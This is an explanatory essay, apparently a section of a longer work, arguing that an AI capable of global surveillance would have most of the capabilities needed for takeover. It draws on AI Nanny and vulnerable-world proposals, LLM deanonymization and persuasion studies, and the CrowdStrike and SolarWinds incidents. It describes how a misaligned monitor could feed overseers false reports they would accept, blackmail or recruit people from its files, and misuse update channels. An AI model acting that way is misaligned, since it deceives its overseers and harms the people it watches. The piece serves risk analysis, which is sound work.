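# Why an AI capable of global monitoring would also be capable of takeover

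## The proposal to have an AI watch the whole world

A global monitor is an AI system meant to detect any attempt at a prohibited catastrophic act, anywhere in the world, in time to stop it. Such acts include releasing an engineered pathogen or building a dangerous AI. Several writers have proposed such a system or worked out what one might look like. They expect technology to put mass destruction within reach of small groups, and they doubt that ordinary policing could cope. The familiar objections are that the monitor would threaten privacy and that whoever runs it could use it to rule as a tyrant. A less familiar objection is that the abilities an AI would need to watch and stop everyone are largely the abilities it would need to seize control itself.

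### Why anyone wants a global monitor

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for the proposal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors, and no institution can reliably settle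 the gravest disputes between states. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would wreck civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and confiscation would fail because the ingredients are everywhere. Deterrence would not stop people who accept being caught or killed. Making people more benevolent would also help little. Bostrom guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause such destruction, would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require, and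 the uncertainty could span several orders of magnitude. Halving their number moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is about 7.5 per cent of the range if the uncertainty spans four orders.

The remaining option is to catch the attempt itself. Bostrom calls this preventive policing, which means stopping highly illegal acts before they happen, with very high reliability, even when no punishment would deter the people attempting them. He describes an extreme version in a vignette called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings in real time. When the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human officer watches and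 listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. Wearers who refuse to stop after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about 140 dollars, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that would be about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. He infers that the scheme may soon be affordable because cameras, storage and computing are getting cheaper and automated content analysis is improving, but he does not derive the 140 dollars from component prices.

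The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would start earlier, by mapping which technologies lie ahead and which of them are dangerous. He also warns that expanded policing, however well meant, could radicalise people and so enlarge the residual. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls Bostrom's answer extreme and suspects that there are other ways out, but doesn't dismiss it. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees for liberty and the power to suppress catastrophic risks, because proving one AI system safe is enough only if well-meaning people build all the powerful ones. Otherwise, somebody still has to find the systems that other people build.

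### Handing the job to an AI

In the High-tech Panopticon software does the sorting and people make the decisions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives the decisions to the machine as well. His AI Nanny, which he presented again in a journal article in 2012, would hold back dangerous technology for a limited time while people work out how to create much more powerful AI safely. He lists its parts:

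- general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", which he glosses as perhaps the distance between humans and apes;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world;
- control of a massive force of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings;
- an explicit set of goals, and a mechanism that selects whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them;
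- built-in content for those goals.

Most of the safety depends on the last item. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against altering its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have mandates to prevent technologies that threaten its other goals, to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to stay open to the suggestion that it is misreading its instructions. It would also have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, which presupposes that the Nanny has that control.

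Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny rests on five premises: nobody can feasibly halt technological progress; progress lets people do more damage with less skill and money; humans will become less able to monitor that progress themselves; a Nanny is much easier to engineer than an AI that reliably brings about a good long-term future; and a permanent brake on technology would be undesirable.

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, a manuscript from about 2018, proposes an "AI Police" whose main purpose is to prevent anyone from creating an unauthorised AI that could improve itself into a superintelligence. It would also watch for biological and nuclear threats. The system would identify the researchers and companies doing banned work, place instruments in every research centre capable of such work, and look for early signs of danger. As a precedent, Turchin cites a New Orleans policing programme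 that used Palantir software to pick out potential offenders from their social network activity for closer watching. He says the AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. He wants it built from narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at particular tasks, because a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to solve. Whether narrow systems could do the job is disputed.

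Detection alone would not enforce a ban. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) argue that an international agency charged with preventing dangerous AI would need authority to use force against laboratories, possibly with cyber or even nuclear weapons. They consider such an agency effectively a single-purpose world government and see little support for one unless a spectacular AI accident happens first.

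These writers differ in how strongly they endorse their proposals. Goertzel endorses his the most. He came to the idea reluctantly, but concludes that trying to build a Nanny is "probably a good idea". Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis, to the degree that it is probable, gives one reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance. He declines to say whether that reason outweighs the dangers, and suggests that anyone acting now might begin with smaller measures, such as tracking key materials and screening staff in biology laboratories. Turchin calls his solution "dangerous but realistic". In his plan for reaching it, a nuclear power turns dominance in information into dominance of the world. He says he does not recommend this plan, but later allows that it could be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. None of the three is promoting a finished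 product, but global monitoring would require the same capabilities however strongly they endorsed it.

### What the job requires

The monitor would have to cover the whole world. Bostrom considers a biological weapon that one malicious user could turn into a pandemic killing billions, and concludes that it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery to prevent this. A country that refused on grounds of privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates, but would export a far greater danger. Likewise, if one secret AI project is enough to cause a catastrophe, monitoring 95 per cent of the world's laboratories would mostly lead the remaining builders to work in the other 5 per cent.

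The monitoring system would also have to be fast. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to kill with it the next. Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days, which is far too little time to start building a surveillance system. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly idle, but admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use it that way. Once running, the system would have to respond between the first visible preparations and the act, and for some weapons that gap may be small.

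Misses would have to be extremely rare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. One in a million, in a population of eight billion, is 8,000 people. A monitor that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let eight through. Civilisation can survive eight ruined cities. It may not survive one release of a sufficiently lethal pathogen. (False alarms are a separate difficulty, and a severe one.)

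Finally, the targets would hide. The High-tech Panopticon gets around individuals' encryption because the camera in each person's tag sees what the wearer types and what appears on the screen. But a government running a secret weapons programme controls its own police, buildings and networks, and can excuse its scientists from wearing the tag. Bostrom concedes that domestic surveillance does little about dangerous states and may even worsen conflict between them, which is why he pairs it with global governance. An AI system that conceals its activity would be even harder to monitor, because software wears no tag and need not type anything. Goertzel considers how his Nanny would notice a rival cleverer than itself, and compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison is reassuring only if everything the Nanny monitors is much less intelligent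 than it is.

These demands require four capabilities. The monitor needs person models to pick out a rare plotter among billions of people. These are representations of individuals that a system can use to predict their traits, beliefs, contacts or behaviour. For coverage and speed, it needs live access to networks and sensors, and the ability to interpret what comes in. Because some targets hide, it also needs intrusion, meaning entry into computer systems without the owner's permission. Finally, it must predict intent from preparations that may look innocent, because it has to step in before the act. Some versions of the job need less of certain capabilities. The High-tech Panopticon needs little intrusion as long as every government cooperates, and a monitor concerned only with AI laboratories might need less detailed models of ordinary citizens.

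### The argument, and what it leaves open

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its designers and overseers did not intend and would reject. A takeover is an AI system gaining control over human affairs that people cannot reverse. With those definitions the argument runs:

1. To do its job, a global monitor needs person models, live access to networks and sensors, intrusion, and prediction of intent.
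2. These capabilities make up most of what an AI system would need for a takeover.
3. A capability acquired for one purpose also serves others.
4. Therefore a misaligned global monitor could seize control.

The argument does not quite establish its conclusion, because a system with most of the capabilities needed for takeover may still lack a necessary one. A system that knew everything but had no physical means of acting would still have to get people or machines to act for it. The proposals tend to include such means, since a monitor that cannot stop anyone is of little use. Goertzel's Nanny has robots, factories and vehicles. Bostrom's scheme has response units and drones, but human officers dispatch them, so the argument is weaker for his scheme than for the Nanny. It becomes stronger as the officers come to rely on the software's judgement, or as operators automate the officers' work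 to save time.

A takeover requires capability (what a system can do), access (what it is connected to and permitted to use) and motive (what it aims at). A highly capable model on an isolated computer has capability without access. A global monitor cannot do its job in isolation, so its builders must give it both, on a scale that no other use of AI obviously calls for. Whether it took over would then depend mainly on its motive, and this argument does not show that it would want to.

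A designer might try to make a global monitor safe by limiting its capability or limiting access to it. Turchin limits capability by keeping the system narrow. Bostrom sketches a way to limit access, called "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent parties give permission, and each decision-maker receives only the information they legitimately need. He has in mind abuse by humans, chiefly despots, intolerant majorities and captured institutions, but the same controls might hinder a misaligned AI, provided that it could not break them or deceive the people who give permission. They are poorly suited to a monitor with strong powers of intrusion, because it may be able to break them.

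Goertzel relies on the Nanny's motives to prevent a takeover. To critics who fear that it would make itself dictator, he answers that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a system whose architecture inclines it towards certain goals has no reason to replace them. This is a fair reply to the worry that good goals would decay, but it does not help if the goals were wrong from the start. A strong inhibition against changing them would then preserve the error. Goertzel calls specifying goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution, and grants that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to remain open to correction. He would want people to get a feel for how such a system behaves before giving it much power.

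According to Turchin and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues accept this for a Nanny as intelligent as Goertzel's, but hope that a weaker system might be powerful enough to control research and still weak enough for people to control. If no such system is possible, a Nanny cannot provide the delay Goertzel wants, because its builders would first have to solve the safety problems they hoped to postpone.

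## Detailed models of individual people

Advertisers and lenders already keep crude person models. A global monitor would need far more detailed ones, and it would need them for everybody.

### Building a person model

Modelling a person in detail involves collecting records, linking them to one identity, inferring what the records leave out, and predicting behaviour. Suppose a forum user called Heron complains about a commuter train, mentions a dissertation on soil bacteria and asks for advice about a divorce. Somebody who collects her posts doesn't yet know who wrote them. Linking connects the posts to a named woman, perhaps because only one soil bacteriologist lives along that railway line. Inference fills in what she never wrote, such as her income or her politics. Prediction uses all of this to guess whether she will change jobs, or whom she would ask for a loan.

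It takes surprisingly little information to link an anonymous record to a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of Americans. Narayanan and Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. But these methods needed tables of data. Identifying someone from ordinary writing took a human investigator, who might need hours for a single account, so investigators kept to high-value targets and most people who wrote under a pseudonym were safe.

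Large language models (LLMs) can do the reading. For the inference step, Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating LLM agents whose developers report 85 to 92 per cent accuracy in extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower cost. Secret police could always learn a great deal about somebody they had already picked out, but a global monitor has to do this for people whom nobody has any reason to suspect, so cost is its main obstacle. The issue has already reached politics, with the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in dispute over domestic mass surveillance in 2026.

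### Putting names to accounts

To test linking, researchers need people whose identities they know but the AI does not. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had posted links to their own LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

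The researchers also tested the agent on people whose names had been deliberately withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that the agent had identified nine of the 33 and got two wrong, though they could not fully verify these matches.

At one to four dollars per person, running the agent once on all eight billion people would cost 8 to 32 billion dollars, compared with about 1.1 trillion dollars a year for Bostrom's neck tags. This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent only identifies people and doesn't monitor them live, and most people have never written hundreds of public posts for it to work from.

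For larger tests the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed procedure:

1. An LLM extracts identifying details from each person's text.
2. A program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for similar texts, and retrieves the nearest candidates.
3. An LLM reads the shortlist and picks one candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the pair.
4. The system attaches a confidence score to each match and discards those below a threshold.

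The threshold trades recall (the share of findable people whom the system finds) against precision (the share of its answers that are right). The researchers gave this procedure 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, and it matched 45.1 per cent of the profiles at 99 per cent precision. The embedding search alone matched 4.4 per cent, and a version of the Netflix method matched 0.1 per cent. So most of the gain came from having a model read the candidates and reason about them.

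People who write more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit film forums, the researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and used the system to match them. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more.

A global monitor would face far larger pools of candidates. When the researchers varied only the number of Hacker News accounts, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 per cent with 1,000 accounts to 55.2 per cent with 89,000. Extrapolating this trend gives about 45 per cent at a million accounts and 27 per cent at 100 million, though 100 million is about a thousand times the largest number tested.

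The other difficulty is that many of the people the system looks for will have no matching account at all. Let π be the share who do have one. Let T be the share of those people whom the system matches correctly and M the share whom it matches wrongly. Let F be the share of people without any matching account for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

When π is small, precision depends mostly on F. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, their system finds about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. For that to hold, F can be at most about one in a million, but they measured it on only 5,000 profiles without a match. The system must therefore have made no false matches at that threshold, since a single one would have put F at one in 5,000 and cut precision to about 4 per cent. The result is encouraging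 for anyone who wants to build such a system, but 5,000 profiles are too few to establish an error rate of one in a million.

The test subjects were also easy to identify, since they had published links to their LinkedIn pages and were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for the average user, and someone planning a massacre may be much more careful than that user. But a state-run monitor could start from records that already include names, and would need to unmask people only where they use pseudonyms.

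### Simulating a person's answers

Predicting what a person will do takes more than a name and a file of facts. Several groups have tried to build "digital twins", which are LLMs that imitate one person using a large amount of text about them.

The best-known early attempt to model individual people is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the simulated people gave the same answer as the real ones 68.85 per cent of the time. When the real people were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure of 85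 per cent comes from dividing each simulated person's accuracy by the real person's consistency, then averaging the results.

Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on the same scale, 14 points below the interview-based agents. The interview helped less in economic games played for real money, where the errors of interview-based agents were not significantly smaller, statistically, than those of agents given a short description of the person.

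*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that anyone can use to build such twins. More than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions on topics including personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. In early tests, the twins predicted people's answers to held-back questions with about 72 per cent accuracy, which is 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again.

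Many of the same researchers then ran a much harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a given article, and put the same questions to their twins. For comparison, they also tested random answers, a model given no information about the person, and a model given only 14 demographic facts. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 where its human answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833.

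| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (LLM answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given a person's answers to 500 questions were not statistically more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who scored high on a question also scored high. But the correlation was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people.

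Peng and colleagues also explain why Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations. Park's group compared answers across questions for one person at a time. Most people give similar answers to many of the questions, so a model can do well on that measure by knowing the typical answers. Peng's group compared answers across people for one question at a time, which shows whether the model can tell people apart.

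A monitor needs to tell people apart. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment to show how this differs from predicting averages. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave every average unchanged but remove all information about individuals. In their tests, twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differed from the average. They also studied what American partisans believe about the other side, a topic on which twins should do well because party membership is directly relevant to the answers. Newer models and richer information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of human respondents researchers needed.

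These results are evidence against the idea that a monitor could soon identify dangerous people by simulating everyone. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping and insufficient individuation among the twins' main faults, and the people a monitor is looking for are by definition unusual. But questionnaire answers contain much less information about a person than years of their messages, purchases and movements, and what people say in a survey is not the same as what they do. Forecasting a person's future acts brings further problems. Nobody has published a comparable test of a model with access to everything a global monitor would see.

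### From knowing people to moving them

Knowing people helps an AI take over only if it helps the AI get them to do things. The obvious way to do that is persuasion, since a system that knows a person well might find the argument that works on them. The evidence for this is mixed.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent. Without them, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over people.

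*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a much larger experiment, with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added little, whereas training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better prompts raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models packed the conversation with factual claims and also tended to be less accurate.

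The larger study is better evidence of how much personalisation usually adds, because its estimates are far more precise and do not depend on one model. Salvi's result may still hold for some models and topics. A preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, suggests that AI's general persuasive skill has meanwhile advanced considerably. It found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real-money donations as professional canvassers did.

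So an AI could be very persuasive without detailed models of individual people, and it would not get that ability from building a global monitor. This weakens one version of the argument, in which surveillance teaches the AI to persuade anyone of anything. But the models in these experiments had modest information about strangers, and the experiments measured opinions or small donations. We can infer little from them about how much a system could influence a person whose correspondence it had read for ten years.

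Person models help more directly with choosing whom to approach. In a study by Heiding and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, LLM agents gathered public information about people and used it to write individual phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening a harmful link. The agents built comprehensive profiles of 88 per cent of their targets, and people clicked the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts. They needed only facts about a person's work and interests, not a deep theory of the person's character.

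Blackmail also depends mainly on facts. A blackmailer needs a damaging secret and some idea of what the victim would do to stop it getting out. A monitor that looks for hidden wrongdoing would collect an enormous number of such secrets, mostly about affairs, debts and petty crimes unrelated to weapons. The weak simulations in Peng's study do little to reduce this risk, because a blackmailer with a true record of an affair doesn't need a digital twin of the victim.

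To find potential mass murderers, the monitor would look for people who have grievances, relevant skills and access to something dangerous. A misaligned system that wanted human accomplices would look for much the same people. It would also know who needed money and who tended not to ask questions. Many of the accomplices would not need to know what they were helping with.

A takeover can tolerate missing far more people than global monitoring can. A monitor must find nearly every plotter, including the careful ones, whereas a system looking for people to coerce or recruit can ignore everyone it is unsure about and pick the easiest cases among billions. In the terms Lermen and colleagues use, the monitor needs high recall, while the system attempting a takeover can succeed with very low recall as long as its precision is high. Current methods are much better at finding some targets with high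 precision than at finding nearly all of them. A person-modelling system could therefore be useless as a global monitor and still be quite good at finding a few hundred people to blackmail.

A system with enough robots or money might be able to take over without detailed models of individual people.

### An AI that does not model people

Some AI safety researchers have considered avoiding the danger by building powerful AI that knows as little as possible about human minds. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was then at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control of advanced AI. They use "human models" to mean any models of human preferences, thinking or behaviour, including the models of approval that many safety proposals rely on.

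Their first reason is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI has a model of what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs a city's transport system and experts review the design. If the AI knows a great deal about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has fitted it to the reviewers, which makes their review less independent.

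Their other main reason is that bugs become more dangerous. An AI with a mistaken goal about abstract puzzles might do harm by accident, but one with a mistaken goal about people could do things that are specifically terrible for them. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system predict which mistakes its overseers would make and which loopholes they would miss. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. They also worry, more speculatively, that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that models of goal-seeking humans might give rise to goal-seeking subsystems inside the AI.

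Garrabrant later explained that he worries less about a system sliding from modelling people into manipulating them than about overseers being unable to tell the two apart, a concern that bears more directly on monitors. If an AI is supposed to think only about physics, overseers can treat any sign that it is thinking about human psychology as a warning, but they lose that signal when thinking about psychology is part of its job.

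Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, proposed a design along these lines. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a reference site he helped to create, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name comes from the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. The restriction is meant to reduce hazards such as the AI deceiving or manipulating its programmers. Such an AI could still understand matter and technology extremely well, which might be enough for some decisively important achievements.

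The restriction would be hard to enforce. The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human or anything humans have partly caused, which includes most of what happens in a city. In one version, people must approve each new subject before the AI may think about it. Arbital points out that this would take a great deal of vigilance if the AI tried to open a new human-modelling domain every second. A commenter on the entry doubts the whole idea, arguing that hardly anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness, and that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something has already gone badly wrong with it.

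Kumar and Garrabrant raise several difficulties themselves. It isn't obvious how to use an AI that knows nothing about people well, or how to tell it what to do, since instructions depend on a shared understanding of what people want. Even a puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. They do not claim their arguments are decisive, and they ask for more work on such systems alongside the usual kind.

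Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind, is more sceptical. He points out that an AI learns about people when they oversee it. It may learn little about them if they give it feedback only on results, such as whether a proof is correct, but if they also judge how it reasons, it has to learn what they consider good reasoning. Shah thinks this kind of oversight could make AI much safer, so giving it up to keep the AI ignorant of people might do more harm than good. Garrabrant largely agrees, but he expects oversight to work less well than Shah does, so he wants people to explore both oversight and keeping AI ignorant of people.

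They agree that the task matters a great deal. Shah would like AI to be directed towards work such as physics and engineering, which needs little knowledge of people, rather than sales and marketing, which needs a lot. Finding would-be mass murderers also needs a lot. A monitor of people cannot be a behaviourist genie in Yudkowsky's sense, because it needs the detailed models of people that such a genie must not have.

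A monitor is also harder to check independently than a transport planner, because it watches the officials who review its reports. It has records of which reports they questioned in the past, how tired they are, and whom they trust. A misaligned monitor could use these records to write reports the officials would accept, such as a false report that a certain laboratory is harmless.

Forbidding a monitoring AI to keep files on its overseers would deprive it of some useful facts, but a system that has learned to model billions of people could probably model the overseers fairly well from how they behave at work. The ban would also leave the overseers unmonitored, even though they would be unusually well placed to help a plotter.

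A more promising restriction is to have the monitor classify what people do without modelling their minds. Bostrom's neck tags come close to this, because the software leaves human officers to judge what the wearer is up to. Such a monitor might recognise that somebody is growing a pathogen without inferring why. But it would struggle when a plotter's preparations look the same as ordinary laboratory work. A monitor that watched only computer chips and data centres might not need models of people at all, but it would miss somebody growing a pathogen.

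## Live access to networks and sensors

A monitor needs current data to catch someone who began growing a pathogen this morning, because a model of that person built from last year's messages would not show it. Bostrom asks for "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and his idea of preventive policing includes both detecting an attempt and intercepting it. It is less clear whether the connections that supply the data would also let the monitor interfere.

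Read access is permission to observe a system, and write access is permission to change it or make it act. A bank grants a monitor read access by sending it copies of transactions, and grants write access if it also lets the monitor freeze accounts. A global monitor is much more dangerous if read access usually comes with write access, and whether it does depends on how the monitor connects.

### What the monitor would connect to

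Most of the sensors that global monitoring would need already exist. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about 6 billion people used the internet in 2025. Telephone companies log who calls whom, when and from roughly where, to route calls and send bills. Windows alone runs on over a billion devices, according to Microsoft figures in OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast more than a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021. The satellite company Planet photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day, in enough detail to show a new building but not a person. More than 11,000 financial institutions exchange payment instructions through the Swift network. Many organisations keep their files with a handful of cloud companies, so a monitor could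 reach a great deal of data through those companies.

Suppose a man is growing a pathogen in a rented garage. Payment records might show that he bought an incubator, and his phone's location would show that he visits the garage every night. A street camera might catch him carrying boxes, while a satellite would show only the garage roof. None of this would reveal what he is growing, but his messages to a friend might.

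Those messages are the hardest part to get. Mobile networks encrypt the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station, but Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that calls then cross the core of the network unprotected, which is where wiretaps work. End-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and receiver's devices can undo, makes such taps very difficult. To read the messages, a monitor therefore has to get them from the phones. A monitor that relied on phones and computers would also miss much of the activity of the roughly 2 billion people who are still offline.

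### Three grades of access

A monitor could connect to these systems in three main ways.

| Grade of access | How it works | What the monitor can send back |
|---|---|---|
| One-way copy | The owner duplicates its data and passes on the copy | Nothing |
| Right to query | The monitor requests certain records, or requests that recording begin | Requests of a few fixed kinds |
| Privileged software on the device | A program with deep access to the device reports what happens there | Updates, settings and commands |

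With a one-way copy, the monitor has no write access, but it gets only what the owner chooses to copy. A right to query the owner's system lets the monitor look more closely at somebody who seems suspicious, but it also gives the monitor a little write access, because a request to tap a phone changes what the telephone exchange does. This power stays small as long as the system accepts few kinds of request and checks each one.

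The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994, already requires American telephone companies to design their systems so that police with a court order can tap a line. The act also forbids interception without lawful authorisation (Electronic Privacy Information Center, 2025).

### Why security software can do more than watch

Privileged software on a device has much more write access. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. Other programs run outside it, in "user mode", and have to go through it to open a file or start another program. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* describes how a security product inside the kernel can intercept file operations and observe running programs. Its makers also want it to be hard to switch off, and malware with more privilege than the product can hide from it or shut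 it down.

Security products usually take frequent updates over the internet, since attackers keep changing their methods. They can usually block programs too, because a warning is of little use after a thief has copied the files. So a product meant to see everything on a machine can also change nearly everything on it, although nobody set out to control the machine. The makers of a global monitor would have the same reasons to give it these powers, and its targets would try harder to hide.

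The security company CrowdStrike accidentally showed how much power this gives the maker. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update to its software on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, but it crashed the computers. SecurityWeek reported that the company's checking program was written for different inputs from those the software received, and that nobody had run the test that would have revealed the mismatch. The software read past the end of a block of memory inside the kernel, which crashed Windows as well as the software.

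Microsoft estimated that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the Windows installations of CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) maintains that an attacker could not have used the bug that crashed the computers to run code remotely or gain extra privileges. But a misaligned monitor that controlled the update channel wouldn't need a bug, because the channel exists to change what the software does on customers' machines.

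Hackers had already used a software company's update channel to break into its customers' networks. The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their own networks. Hackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid a back door in updates released between March and June 2020. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The hackers went on to exploit far fewer organisations, which the White House counted in February 2021 as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

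Orion was a good starting point for the hackers because customers had given it wide access to their networks so that it could monitor them. The hackers still had to break into SolarWinds and then avoid being noticed. A misaligned AI monitor could skip the break-in if its operators let it write or approve its own updates.

Microsoft has since tried to let security products monitor a machine without being able to crash it. In November 2024 it announced that makers of these products would have to release updates to one group of machines at a time while checking for harm. Microsoft (2024) also promised to let the products run outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November that a platform for doing so was generally available on Windows 11. According to IlSoftware.it, Windows now notifies a security product about activity involving files, running programs, system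 settings and certain internal objects. The product applies its own rules and can request that Windows block something. Windows has ways to recover if a faulty rule causes trouble when the computer starts.

This is good evidence that software can see a great deal without running in the kernel. Security products keep some power, though, because they can still request a block, and a bad rule can still stop a program that somebody needs. Microsoft holds the rest because it controls the kernel. A global monitor designed like this would be safer only if the companies that maintain the operating systems remained independent of it. The change will take time, since security companies won't all move their products at once. Cybernews' *Microsoft finds a way to prevent the Blue Screen of Death* reports that some other software will stay in the kernel because it needs the speed.

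Microsoft is selling AI systems that both watch and act. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication Dark Reading, describes a product called Perception, in which some AI agents detect attacks and others repair the damage. Related controls let a company's administrators find 60 types of AI agent on employees' computers and restrict any they have not approved. These controls resemble a small, local version of Turchin's AI Police, and they combine detection with restriction from the start.

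### Wiretaps in the wrong hands

In Athens in 2004, intruders with write access to Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges took control of them and used their built-in wiretapping functions to eavesdrop on the company's customers.

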